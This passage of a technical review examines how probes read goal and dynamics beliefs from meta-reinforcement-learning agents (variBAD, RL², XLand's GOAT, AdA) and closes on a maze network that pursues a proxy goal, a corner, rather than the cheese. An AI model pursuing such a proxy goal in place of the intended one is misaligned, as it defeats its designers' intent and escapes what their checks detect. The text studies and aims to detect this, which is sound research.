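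A reward decoder also does not protect against proxy goals. Suppose again that a lit lamp sits on the rewarded box in every training episode of the corridor. If the lamp is part of the state, the reward decoder can predict the reward from the robot's distance to the lamp, without using m. Storing the rewarded colour would then increase the KL penalty without improving any prediction, so training would tend to remove the colour from the belief. A researcher who inspected m might find no trace of the intended goal.

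The gridworld also cannot show whether a goal reading is separate from physics or layout, because moves work the same way in every task and the agent always starts in the same corner. There are no objects, so the goal is just a location, as in the corridor without boxes.

### One factor at a time in the locomotion tasks

The other experiments used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In AntDir and HalfCheetahDir, a robot has to run either forwards or backwards, and in HalfCheetahVel it has to run at a particular speed. Only the reward function varies in these three. In Walker, the physical parameters of the body vary and the goal stays the same.

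A probe that identified "the task" in any of them would therefore not show whether the agent separates goal from physics. A crossed design is needed to test this.

These experiments did not use both the reward and transition terms of the likelihood either. According to *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, variBAD learns only the relevant decoder when only rewards or only transitions differ between tasks. In the locomotion tasks, Zintgraf and colleagues used only a reward decoder, even for Walker, where the dynamics vary, because it performed better. The gridworld setup also lists no transition decoder. The published results therefore don't show how the numbers in m would be divided between the two decoders if both were used.

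In HalfCheetahDir, the latent numbers settle within a few steps and have opposite signs for "left" and "right", so a linear probe would probably find the direction at once. But the robot's current state might reveal the goal almost as well. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a cheetah already running at the correct speed can infer its task from its own velocity, which is part of the state. They suggest training a separate model to predict the true task from the latent numbers, but did not run this probe. Its results would need to be compared with those of a probe on the robot's current state, preferably just after a restart, when the robot is standing still under every goal.

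### Separate codes for goal and physics

Some designers have tried to separate dynamics from reward more fully within the agent. An early attempt was *Decoupling dynamics and reward for transfer learning* (2018), by Zhang, Satija and Pineau. As Zintgraf and colleagues describe it, the agent had separate modules for dynamics and reward, but both shaped a single latent representation, which the policy used. In the paper's test, reusing the encoder in new environments helped learning. This shows that the representation is useful, but not which part of it holds the goal.

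Several recent designs make a different separation. Soufi Enavati and colleagues, for example, separate task inference from the policy by giving the belief model only states and rewards, without the agent's actions. They evaluated the design by how well an agent adapted to simulated robot-arm tasks. Withholding the actions could make physics harder to infer. If the corridor robot could choose to stand still, a model that didn't see its actions couldn't tell a slip from a pause, although it would still have the evidence about which box gives the reward.

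In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) separate the current state from the task context. A memory produces a context vector from the agent's experience, and the policy receives this vector alongside the current state, much as variBAD's policy does. When they removed the separate state input, so that the context vector had to carry both kinds of information, success on the training tasks hardly changed, but success on new tasks fell. The drop was largest in PointMaze, where an agent searches a seven-by-seven maze for a goal that gives the only reward. It was smaller in one set of robot-arm tasks and slight in another.

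This suggests that a memory generalises better when it does not also have to encode the agent's current position. Leaving out the position would also make a probe's results easier to interpret, because a probe can pick up the agent's position instead of the goal. But goal and physics still share the context vector, and METTA has no decoders that would require it to represent either. In the larger sets of robot-arm tasks, the agent also receives the goal's coordinates as input, so its memory mainly has to identify the type of task.

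Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a real test of separate goal and physics codes. They combined 20 target speeds with 20 sets of physical parameters, such as mass and friction, to make 400 tasks for a simulated cheetah, and did the same with 15 target positions and 15 parameter sets for an ant. The agents trained on about half the combinations, which included every goal and every physics setting at least once.

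Each agent had one encoder for the goal and another for the physics, and its policy received the two codes side by side. Training used labels for both factors. For each goal label, the researchers kept a running average of the goal encoder's output and penalised the encoder when its output in a task differed from that average. They did the same for physics. If the penalty fell to zero, the goal code for a given speed would be identical under every physics setting, and no probe could recover the physics from it.

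To test the agents on new combinations, Wu and colleagues joined the stored average for the goal to the stored average for the physics and ran the policy without letting it explore. It did significantly better than two other methods that also had no experience of the new task, and it outperformed agents that had first explored the task for eight episodes. In a further test, a real robot had to insert a peg into a tilted hole. The robot collected experience with one direction of tilt, combined the resulting physics code with goal codes from simulation, and succeeded in 73.3 percent of attempts at the other directions.

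In this experiment, a goal code learned under some physical conditions steered the policy under others, which is better evidence that the policy uses the code than a probe alone could give. It is weaker evidence that the codes separate goal from physics cleanly, because an agent can earn a good return with a poor physics code if the physics has little effect on which actions are best. Wu and colleagues checked the codes directly only in a two-dimensional plot, where the goals were clearly distinct and similar physics settings tended to lie near each other. They did not try to predict the physics from the goal code, or the goal from the physics code. Because they supplied the labels, the experiment also cannot show whether an agent would learn to separate the two without them.

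Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the desired speed and the length of a body part in three simulated robots, and trained an encoder, without labels for either factor, to summarise each task in a single vector of ten numbers. They measured disentanglement, which is high if each number in the vector depends on only one factor. The table gives disentanglement scores, from 0 to 1, for four ways of training the encoder.

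| Training objective | Cheetah | Finger | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward and next state one step ahead | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Make codes similar within a task and different between tasks | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Predict rewards and encoded states several steps ahead | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Predict several steps ahead and make codes differ between tasks | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The objective in the first row is the closest to variBAD's, although this encoder learned from recorded data and had no KL term. It left the factors considerably mixed, so training on both rewards and transitions does not by itself assign goal and physics to different parts of the code. Under the usual entropy-based formula, if all the numbers in the vector were equally mixed, a score of 0.20 would mean that about 76 percent of each number's dependence was on one factor and 24 percent on the other.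 At 0.50, the split would be about 89 to 11.

However, a low score does not rule out that each factor can be read separately. The mixed code of g + f and g − f would score zero, although both factors are easy to recover from it. A probe for speed that is trained on some body lengths and still works on others would settle the matter, but Nakhaei and colleagues did not report one.

They did find a sign that learning to predict physics can keep an encoder from capturing the goal. When the encoder learned only from predictions several steps ahead, it often failed to tell tasks apart, especially where the tasks differed only in reward, such as the direction in which an ant should run. One possible reason is that the objective adds the error in a 512-number code for the next state to the error in a single reward, so the reward may have too little influence. If so, adding a transition decoder to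 variBAD could make the goal harder to find in m.

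## RL² agents: what memory holds when only reward trains it

The belief in variBAD is readable partly because its designers trained it to support predictions. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had earlier trained recurrent networks on families of tasks using reward alone. If an RL² agent's memory holds the current goal, it does so because that helped the agent earn reward. These agents are therefore a better guide than variBAD to what a probe would find in an ordinary adaptive agent.

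### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in memory

At each step, the network of Duan and colleagues receives the current state, its last action, its last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode, then chooses the next action. A trial consists of several episodes of the same task. The memory carries over between episodes within a trial and resets when a new trial brings a new task. During training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward per trial, and after training only the memory changes.

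This objective doesn't include the task's identity. Duan and colleagues argue that the agent must still act on its belief about which task it faces, as long as different tasks require different strategies. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pressure to explore as similarly implicit, since learning about the task early raises the reward in later episodes. Both arguments concern the agent's behavior and don't establish how its memory stores the task.

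In one experiment, the agent searched small mazes for a hidden target, with two episodes per maze. In the best training run, successful paths took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. The improvement shows that the agent remembered something useful from the first episode, but the walls and the target stayed in place for both episodes, so it could have remembered the layout, the target's location or both.

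Wang and colleagues tested their agent on two-armed bandits. When they removed the previous step's reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. The agent therefore depends on past rewards to work out which arm is better, but this result doesn't show what it stores about them.

### Replacing memory with the task's identity

Alver and Precup tried to find out what an RL² agent's memory carries between episodes by replacing that memory. They trained a comparison agent, RL¹, whose memory they wiped after every episode, and from the second episode on they gave RL¹ the current task's identity as an input. They reasoned that if RL¹ behaved like RL², then RL²'s memory must have been carrying a belief about the task's identity.

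The first environment was a bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other never gave any. Each pull was an episode, and a trial had ten episodes. Both agents averaged 9.5, the best possible score, because the first pull is a guess and the other nine can all be rewarded. The second environment was a corridor with a reward of 10 at either the left or the right end. Both agents searched for the reward in the first episode, walked straight to it in the second, and took 15.5 steps on average.

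The matching scores are what one would expect if RL² stores a belief about the goal, but agents with different internal states can behave identically, and Alver and Precup never read the memory. Their test shows only that the task's identity is an adequate substitute for whatever RL² carried over, which may not have been the identity itself.

An agent could match these results without any memory. In the bandit, the input includes the last action and reward, which are enough to identify the rewarded arm. An agent that repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one scores 9.5. In the corridor, the agent could keep walking in the direction of its last step and turn around at an end that gives no reward. In Alver and Precup's formulation, the first input after a restart still includes the last action and reward, so this rule would send the agent straight back to the correct end.

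Reading the memory would not have separated the goal from physics either, because the tasks differed only in reward. The goal's identity also coincides with its location, as in the earlier corridor without boxes.

Alver and Precup use their account to explain a known failure, in which an RL² agent that had learned to steer a simulated ant forwards could not steer it backwards. In their view, the agent could not form a correct belief about running backwards because that was not one of its training tasks. If they are right, a probe can find only the distinctions between goals that were useful to the agent in training.

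### State machine simulation

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared the internal states of RL² agents with those of an ideal reasoner, treating both as state machines. A state machine has a rule g that computes the new state from the old state and a new input, and a rule f that computes the output from the same two things. The RL² agent's state is its memory. The ideal reasoner's state is the smallest summary of the evidence that still allows optimal decisions. In a two-armed bandit, this summary is the number of successes and failures on each arm.

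Machine M simulates machine N if some map φ translates the states of N into states of M so that, for every state s that N can reach and every input x,

φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)).

The first equation requires the translated states to change as M's own states would. The second requires both machines to produce the same output. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

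Trained networks can meet these conditions only approximately. The researchers therefore run both machines on the same inputs, train a small network as φ, and measure two errors on new episodes. State dissimilarity is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the other machine's actual states. Output dissimilarity is the change in output when the other machine acts from the translated states. For bandits, they measure this change in terms of reward.

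A probe that predicts the exact belief from memory covers only part of the simulation test, which also checks whether the belief determines the memory. Suppose the corridor robot is back in the middle after finding no reward at the left end, or after finding a reward at the right end. An ideal reasoner holds the same belief in both cases, that the goal is on the right. If the robot's memory also records which end it visited, its memory state differs between the two cases, and no function of the belief can reproduce both states. If the states lie two units apart, the best single prediction is the point halfway between them, with a squared error of 1 in each case, even though a probe for the goal could still be right every time.

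The output comparison tests whether the information in the exact belief is enough to drive the agent's policy, which a probe cannot show. The researchers compute a memory state from that belief, place it in the agent's network and let the network act. If the network then behaves as well as the ideal reasoner, the information is enough. This is a version of the copying test described earlier, but it replaces the whole memory instead of only the goal component.

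### Near-optimal behaviour without the minimal belief

Mikulik and colleagues applied the test to ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the ideal solution. The trained agents behaved almost exactly like the ideal reasoner. The maps from memory to belief had low errors in both states and outputs. The maps from belief to memory sometimes had output errors too large to ignore, so the agents did not always simulate the ideal reasoner accurately.

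Their explanation is that the agents remember more than they need. For someone estimating the bias of a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are equivalent, since each contains two heads and one tail. A recurrent network may store them differently, and training does not specifically push it to merge them. A probe can still read the goal from a memory with this extra detail, but it could pick up the other information instead.

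The state comparison by Mikulik and colleagues could miss information that affects behaviour but accounts for little of the variance in an agent's memory. Before comparing states, they reduced each memory to its two to four main directions of variation, the same number of dimensions as the ideal summary. These directions covered between 88 and 97 percent of the variance in the trained agents' memories.

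de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, found other departures from an exact belief. They treated the memory of a reward-trained agent as its single best guess about the task. They then estimated the uncertainty around that guess from how strongly the network's output depends on its memory. The implied beliefs were overconfident, yet they did not settle into a stable distribution. The method assumes a particular form for the belief, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that this form does not fully fit the agents. Still, if memory keeps drifting after the evidence is in, a probe trained at one time step may fail at a later one even though the goal belief has not changed. Researchers should therefore test a probe at steps it was not trained on.

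### Adding prediction to the same agent

Kuo and colleagues asked whether training on prediction brings memory closer to the exact belief. They compared RL² with an agent that was identical except for two added decoders. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow bottleneck layer, which is the policy's only input. Reward trains all of RL² but only the policy in the predictive agent. The predictive agent's recurrent layer and bottleneck are instead trained to predict the next observation and reward. This agent differs from variBAD mainly in that its decoders predict only one step ahead.

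The most relevant task is the latent goal cart, the track described earlier, with a hidden goal at +1 or −1. The agent sets the cart's velocity and observes its position. Both agents came close to the best possible return, so their scores don't show any difference in their memories.

The oracle bandit is harder. It has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target. The best strategy is to pull the oracle once and then the target five times, for an average total of 25.55 before discounting. An agent that searches the ten ordinary arms without pulling the oracle averages 14.4.

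The table gives state dissimilarities, in hundredths, for the trained agents. Lower values mean a better match.

| Task and layer | Memory to belief: RL² | Memory to belief: with prediction | Belief to memory: RL² | Belief to memory: with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, bottleneck | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |
| Cart, recurrent layer | 0.64 | 0.19 | 36.02 | 32.78 |
| Oracle bandit, bottleneck | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
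| Oracle bandit, recurrent layer | 0.51 | 0.14 | 53.72 | 39.33 |

Prediction also reduced the bottleneck's output dissimilarities. In the cart task, the dissimilarity for the map from memory to belief fell from 0.3368 to 0.1583. In the oracle bandit, the dissimilarity for the map from belief to memory fell from 0.1201 to 0.0326. Kuo and colleagues report that the predictive agent's bottleneck was closer to the ideal in both directions on both tasks.

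### What the cart's memory holds

If the cart's state dissimilarities are on the same scale as the exact belief, the probability of a goal at +1 can be estimated from the RL² bottleneck with a typical error of about 15 percentage points, and from the predictive bottleneck with an error of about 5. Training on reward alone therefore produced a memory that allowed a rough estimate of the goal belief, and predictive training made the estimate more accurate.

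However, the cart's position could account for some of this success. Kuo and colleagues tested the maps on the trajectories of an ideal agent, which heads for whichever goal seems more likely, so after a few steps a cart on the right usually means that the agent's belief favours +1. A position-only baseline would show how much the memory adds, and reading the memory at the midpoint of a scripted run would remove the problem.

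Position also complicates the reverse comparison. The policy's only input is the bottleneck, and it must detect when the cart has arrived, so the bottleneck presumably encodes the cart's position. The probability of a goal at +1 does not determine that position, so it cannot fully determine the bottleneck either. The remaining error of 13.16 may therefore come from position information rather than a flaw in the goal belief. Squared errors also grow with the size of the activations, so the reverse scores of two agents are comparable only if their memories are on a common scale.

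Prediction did not make the belief easier to recover in every task. In two bandits whose payout rates changed over time, the map from memory to belief worked better for the RL² bottleneck, with errors (in hundredths) of 0.34 against 0.93 in one and 0.04 against 0.33 in the other. Prediction more consistently reduced how much the bottleneck held besides the belief. This benefit did not extend to the recurrent layer, which in the cart task was almost as far from a minimal belief as RL²'s recurrent layer.

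Kuo and colleagues also used the reward signal to help train the predictive agent's memory. In the cart task, the error in mapping memory to belief rose only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.30. RL²'s weaker result therefore seems to come from the absence of prediction rather than from training with reward. Removing the KL term, which keeps the code compact, raised the error to 1.75.

### A goal in memory that the agent does not use

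In the oracle bandit, RL² learned to pull the oracle first but then failed to use the answer consistently. The table shows that a map from the recurrent layer recovered the belief about the target arm fairly well, with an error of 0.51, while a map from the bottleneck, the policy's only input, had an error of 6.45. The scores varied widely between training runs, but on average much of the information in the recurrent layer seems to have been lost or scrambled before it reached the policy.

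A researcher who probed only the recurrent layer could therefore have identified the target arm while the agent kept pulling other arms. The recurrent layer may just have kept a record of the oracle's payout, as an untrained network can. The agent's memory contained the goal, but the agent did not reliably pursue it, even though the task did not reward a proxy.

The predictive agent also coped better with a change in the task. In a game called dynamic Tiger, an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can first give up some reward to listen for it. The tiger sometimes moves. Kuo and colleagues trained agents with listening that was 70 percent accurate and tested them at 80 percent. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, compared with −25.6 for RL². This fits the idea that a cleaner belief transfers more easily, but the two agents also learned differently,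 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the belief.

### A belief network trained on task descriptions

Designers usually know which task they have set, so they can also train an agent's belief about the task directly. Humplik and colleagues added a separate recurrent network that learned to predict a description of the task, such as the target's location or the required speed, from the agent's experience. The agent received the activations of this network's last hidden layer as an extra input. Reward did not train the belief network, and the agent needed the descriptions only during training. The baseline was essentially RL² with a different training algorithm.

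The extra input helped in all four simulated-robot environments that Humplik and colleagues tested, where the agent had to find a hidden target or run at an unknown speed. In each, the agent with the belief network outperformed every agent that had learned without task descriptions. But in a simpler target search, the belief network did not help an agent whose training algorithm discarded old experience, which left the network too little data to learn from efficiently.

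Where the agent learned the descriptions also mattered. In another version, the same prediction task directly shaped the memories of the policy and of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. This version did worse than the one with a separate belief network, even though both had the same labels.

Alver and Precup interpret these experiments differently. They say the extra input leaves the final behaviour of RL² qualitatively unchanged because RL² already has a belief of its own. The two accounts are compatible if both agents learn the same search strategy but one learns it faster or carries it out better. The gains suggest that reward alone is an inefficient way to acquire a usable belief, but they do not show that a fully trained RL² agent lacks one.

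Humplik and colleagues could also read an inferred goal directly from the belief network. In their Numpad environment, a ball has to roll over up to four tiles of a three-by-three grid in an unknown order. The network's probability for the true order rose sharply whenever the ball first reached the next tile in the sequence. Once the first two tiles were known, the network correctly predicted that the third would be next to them, since every valid sequence runs between neighbouring tiles.

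This belief concerns an order of tiles, so it is closer to goal identity than a target location is. But the agent sees correctly visited tiles light up, so a probe on the current input would already predict part of the order. The policy could also have its own memory alongside the belief network, and might act on information missing from the displayed belief. As with variBAD, the belief is readable by design, so it is little evidence about what reward-trained memory contains.

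### Unknown rewards and unknown physics together

None of these readings of memory came from tasks that hid both the goal and the physics, although Duan and colleagues did train RL² on such tasks. Each task had ten states and five actions. The researchers drew the average rewards and transition probabilities independently at random, so the agent had to learn both what was rewarded and where its actions led.

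On these tasks, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2 over ten episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes it fell slightly behind, with 1,914 against 1,974. Reward alone can therefore train a memory that supports adaptation to unknown goals and unknown physics at once.

These tasks would suit a crossed test because the exact belief splits into estimates of the average rewards and counts of the observed transitions, and researchers could calculate the evidence ceiling for each. Duan and colleagues measured only the reward the agent collected, so their results don't show whether its memory kept the two separate.

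## XLand: an agent that is told its goal and must recognise success

An agent that receives its goal as an input does not need to infer its task, but it may still have to work out whether it has succeeded. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained such agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast number of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the training and an analysis of one agent's activations. The agent's policy never receives the reward, so it can recognise success only by comparing what it sees with its goal.

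### Goals built from predicates

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. The world is the layout, meaning the terrain and the starting positions of objects and players. Physics hardly varies, because players always move in the same way and objects have similar physical properties. The main exceptions are the other players, whose actions are part of the dynamics from the agent's point of view, and a gadget that either freezes objects or briefly removes objects and players.

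Goals are made of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the orange floor". Four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) between players, objects and floors yield 212 predicates. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. The reward in state s is

r_g(s) = max over options i of [ min over predicates j in option i of φ_ij(s) ],

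where φ_ij(s) is 1 if predicate j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow pyramid, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the sphere far from the pyramid, with no opponent in view, gets max(min(1, 0), 0) = 0. If the opponent then comes into view, the reward becomes 1. The agent collects this reward at every step on which the goal is satisfied, over an episode of 900 steps.

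The goal input therefore contains the goal's identity and the full success criterion, but not the target's location, so the agent has to find the purple sphere by looking.

The test tasks come close to a crossed design for goal and layout. Stooke and colleagues kept the test games and worlds out of training and paired them at random. Every test world also contains one object of each colour and shape, so an agent can't infer the goal from which objects are present. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve.

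### How the goal reaches the policy

The agent's recurrent core, an LSTM, processes the images and signals about any object the agent is holding, but it does not receive the goal. A separate module turns the goal into an embedding of 256 numbers. A small network called the predicate predictor uses the core's output to estimate which of the goal's predicates are currently true.

The goal-attention module (GOAT) uses the goal embedding and the predicted predicates to pick out relevant parts of the core's output, once for the whole goal and once for each option. It then estimates the return the agent would get by pursuing each until the end of the episode. If an option's estimated return is higher than the whole goal's, GOAT shifts its output towards the version computed for that option. The policy acts on GOAT's output.

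In one example, an agent had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The agent could not see the sphere at first, and the value of the whole goal stayed close to that of the floor option. After about 2.5 seconds the sphere came into view, the value of the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

Of anything in the agent, these option values come closest to showing what it is pursuing. They are readable by design, like variBAD's predictions, and they influence the policy because GOAT uses them to weight its output. But they only compare the options listed in the goal input, so a proxy goal would not appear among them.

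An ideal agent would value a goal at least as highly as each of its options, since it could pursue any of them. The trained agent's value estimates passed this consistency check about 90 percent of the time for goals with several options. Training included losses that encouraged this consistency. An agent that assigned the same value to everything would pass every time, so the 90 percent figure is little evidence that the values are correct.

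### Mapping the activations

Stooke and colleagues analysed the outputs of the recurrent core, the goal embedding module and GOAT. They report collecting 30,000 episodes on test tasks in the main text, but 3,000 in the appendix, with 60 moments sampled from each episode for a total of 180,000 states.

They fitted a Kohonen network to each module's activations, without using labels. The network has 900 units fixed in a grid over a disc, and each unit also has an adjustable position in the space of activations. For every recorded activation, training finds the nearest unit and moves that unit and its neighbours on the disc a little closer to the activation. Similar activations end up at the same unit or at neighbouring ones, which gives a two-dimensional map of the module's activity.

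The labels come in afterwards. For a property such as "the agent is holding an object", the researchers computed the share of each unit's states that had the property. If the share at a unit reached some threshold T, they predicted that all of its states had the property. They scored these predictions by balanced accuracy,

BAC = max over T of ½ [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ],

where TP and TN are the fractions of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN those of false positives and false negatives. The score averages the accuracy on states with the property and the accuracy on states without it. If the agent succeeded in only one state out of ten, always predicting "no success" would be 90 percent accurate but would have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. Stooke and colleagues counted a property as present in a module if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

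| Property | What the label records | Where it was readable |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the state is from roughly the first half of the episode | Core and GOAT output, but not the goal embedding |
| Holding | Whether the agent is holding an object | Core and GOAT output, but not the goal embedding |
| Number of options | Whether the goal has one option or several | Goal embedding, but not GOAT output |
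| Success | Whether the goal is satisfied now | GOAT output |
| Distance from success | Whether one predicate or several must change | Goal embedding and, less distinctly, GOAT output |
| Full knowledge | Whether the predictor is right about every predicate in the goal | None of the three |

A single unit was nearly enough to decode some properties. Stooke and colleagues found individual units with a balanced accuracy above 75 percent for time, success, high expected return and being several predicates away from success.

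Because the map is fitted without labels, a positive result means that the property is prominent in the module's activity. A linear probe trained on the labels could detect a much fainter signal, so such a probe might still decode the number of options from GOAT's output.

### What the map shows about the goal

The number of options is the property closest to goal identity. Finding it in the goal embedding is trivial, but it is absent from GOAT's output. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the policy doesn't need it there, because any decision that depends on the number of options can be made within the goal embedding. The architecture may also explain its absence, because GOAT's output can shift to a version computed for a single option.

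*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* does not test whether a module's activity reveals which goal applies, for example whether the target is the purple sphere or the yellow one. Testing GOAT's output this way would at least have shown whether the object's identity reaches the policy. A result from the recurrent core would have been harder to interpret. The core doesn't receive the goal, but an agent told to hold the purple sphere spends much of the episode looking at a purple sphere in its hand, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the agent sees.

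The scoring also makes properties fixed by the goal look easier to read than they are. Stooke and colleagues don't describe a separate set of states for testing, so they seem to have used the same states to label each unit and to measure its accuracy. The test set has 1,678 pairings of a game with a world. If each game's embedding stays near one place on the map, a typical unit holds only one or two games. A unit with one game always scores 100 percent, and a unit with two averages 75 percent even if the labels are random. A control with shuffled labels, or a test on new games, would show how much of a score comes from this memorisation.

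Another problem is that the size of a goal partly predicts its distance from success, because a goal with a single predicate can never be more than one predicate away from being satisfied. Researchers would need to compare goals of the same size to show that the embedding also tracks progress.

### Predicates of options the agent is not following

Stooke and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the agent has a good but focused understanding of its surroundings. They think that it attends mainly to the predicates of the option it is pursuing, and that no module contains the state of the other predicates.

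However, the label for full knowledge records whether the predictor is right about all of those other predicates, not whether they are true. This should be hard to read from the network, because if some signal reliably showed that a yes-or-no prediction was wrong, the predictor could use it to reverse its answer. The predictor is also trained on every predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent isn't following, so the core's output may contain a good deal of information about them. A separate probe for each predicate would show how much.

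The researchers also tested a narrower property, that the goal is satisfied and the predictor is right about every predicate in the active option. This property was well represented. But if the predictor is usually right when the agent succeeds, the property's label is almost the same as the label for success, so the result adds little.

### Reading success without a reward input

The agent's recognition of success is the informative result, because its input doesn't state whether the goal has been met. The same scene can satisfy one goal but not another, so the agent has to combine images with the goal to tell whether it has succeeded. It did this for games and worlds it had never encountered in training.

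However, training explicitly taught the agent to recognise the components of success. Its predicate predictor learned from the true values of the predicates, which the simulator supplied as labels. The agent then had to learn only how to combine these values according to the reward formula, which takes the minimum for each option and then the maximum over the options.

The value estimates also carry information about success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lasting success that has already begun is worth almost 100, while one that begins 100 steps later is worth about 37, so an accurate value estimate tends to be high during success. The value network used for training also receives the last reward, and a loss pulls its estimate and GOAT's own towards each other. The reward therefore helped to shape the activations the policy uses, even though the policy doesn't receive the reward.

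The success reading is therefore not evidence that reward alone would produce such a representation. Stooke and colleagues retrained agents without GOAT, and performance fell by about 30 percent, but they didn't repeat the analysis of activations on those agents. Repeating it on an agent trained without the predicate labels would show whether the labels are necessary for the representation.

A simpler cue might also explain part of the score. The agent earns reward on every step of success, so it often has reason to stay where it is. Unchanging images could then indicate success without reference to the goal. An input baseline would measure this, but Stooke and colleagues report neither such a baseline nor a comparison with an untrained network.

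Because the goal enters only after the recurrent core, researchers could record one sequence of images and run the later modules on it twice, once with a goal that the final scene satisfies and once with a goal that it doesn't. The images and the core's output would be identical in both runs, so a probe that used only the scene would score 50 percent. Any higher score would have to come from combining the scene with the goal.

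It is also unclear how the policy uses the success signal. In one hand-picked example, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the black and yellow ones were both near the purple one but not near each other. It shuffled them for about 50 seconds, reached a correct arrangement and then left them alone. Yet its value estimate and activations lacked the pattern that Stooke and colleagues associate with a "content" agent. The agent may have stopped for a reason that their map does not capture. To test whether the signal matters, one could copy GOAT's activations from a success state into an unsuccessful one and see whether the agent stops working towards its goal. The paper reports no intervention on activations.

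### Changing the goal in mid-episode

Stooke and colleagues did intervene on the goal input. In 500 test tasks with single-predicate goals, they extended the episodes to one and a half times the normal length, changed the agent's goal after the first third, and scored the agent on the rest, which was as long as a normal episode. The other players stood idle. For comparison, they ran an agent whose memory they wiped when the goal changed.

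When its goal changed mid-episode, the agent scored almost the same with its existing memory as with a fresh one, although it had always kept one goal per episode in training. Its behaviour evidently depends on its current goal, and any traces of the old goal in memory do little harm. An agent that had merely formed a habit early in the episode would have scored worse with its existing memory.

The appendix attributes this flexibility partly to the architecture. Because GOAT comes after the recurrent core, the network has to split its processing into goal-dependent and goal-independent parts. The core has no stored goal to overwrite. An RL² agent would face a harder test, since it would first have to notice from its rewards that the goal had changed and then update its memory.

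Keeping the memory could also have had a small disadvantage that doesn't show in the equal scores. The agent that kept its memory had spent a third of the episode in the same world and might have remembered where things were. If that knowledge helped, something else must have offset the benefit. Comparing this agent with one that had pursued the new goal from the beginning would separate the two effects.

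### AdA, which has to discover hidden rules

DeepMind's successor agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), does have to infer part of its task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) presents AdA and adds production rules to XLand. When a rule's condition is met, for example when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, the objects in the condition disappear and others may appear in their place. The agent receives a description of the rules, but the designers can hide some or all of it. Like an RL² agent, AdA attempts the same task several times and keeps its memory between attempts.

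In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. AdA tries combinations in its early attempts and later goes straight to the ones that work. Its score improved with further attempts on more than 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks, so its memory must carry something useful from one attempt to the next.

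AdA, however, has to infer the dynamics. Its goal is still an input, as in 2021, so decoding the goal would again be trivial. The previous step's reward is now also an input, and the agent gets reward exactly when its goal is satisfied, so decoding success would no longer be informative either.

The hidden rule is the natural target for a probe. Bauer and colleagues study AdA's behaviour and how its performance depends on memory length, network size and the choice of training tasks, but their main experiments do not include a probe of its memory. It remains to be tested whether the rules AdA discovers can be read from its memory separately from the goal.

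Such a probe would need careful baselines, because the goal itself reveals part of the answer. To generate a training task, the designers first sample a goal and then add a chain of rules that produces the objects it mentions. If the goal is to hold a black cube and none is in sight, some rule must create one, and a probe could infer this from the goal input before the agent has tried anything. A crossed test would pair the same goal with different rules for making the cube, then check whether the probe can decode from AdA's memory which pair of objects works, once the agent has found out.

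## A maze-solving network that tracks the cheese and sometimes ignores it

XLand's agents received their goal as an input, and RL² agents could infer theirs from past rewards. A maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues trained has no goal input, reward input or memory, so it is not an adaptive agent. The intended goal doesn't vary either, because the reward is always for reaching a piece of cheese. The network is relevant here because its behaviour sometimes fits a proxy rather than the intended goal. In some mazes it steers a mouse to the cheese, and in others it steers the mouse past the cheese towards the top-right corner. The cheese was always near that corner in training.

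This network pursues different goals in different mazes, unlike the corridor robot, which always followed the lamp. Researchers can therefore compare the network's activations when it pursues one goal with its activations when it pursues the other.

### Fifteen networks and fifteen training regions

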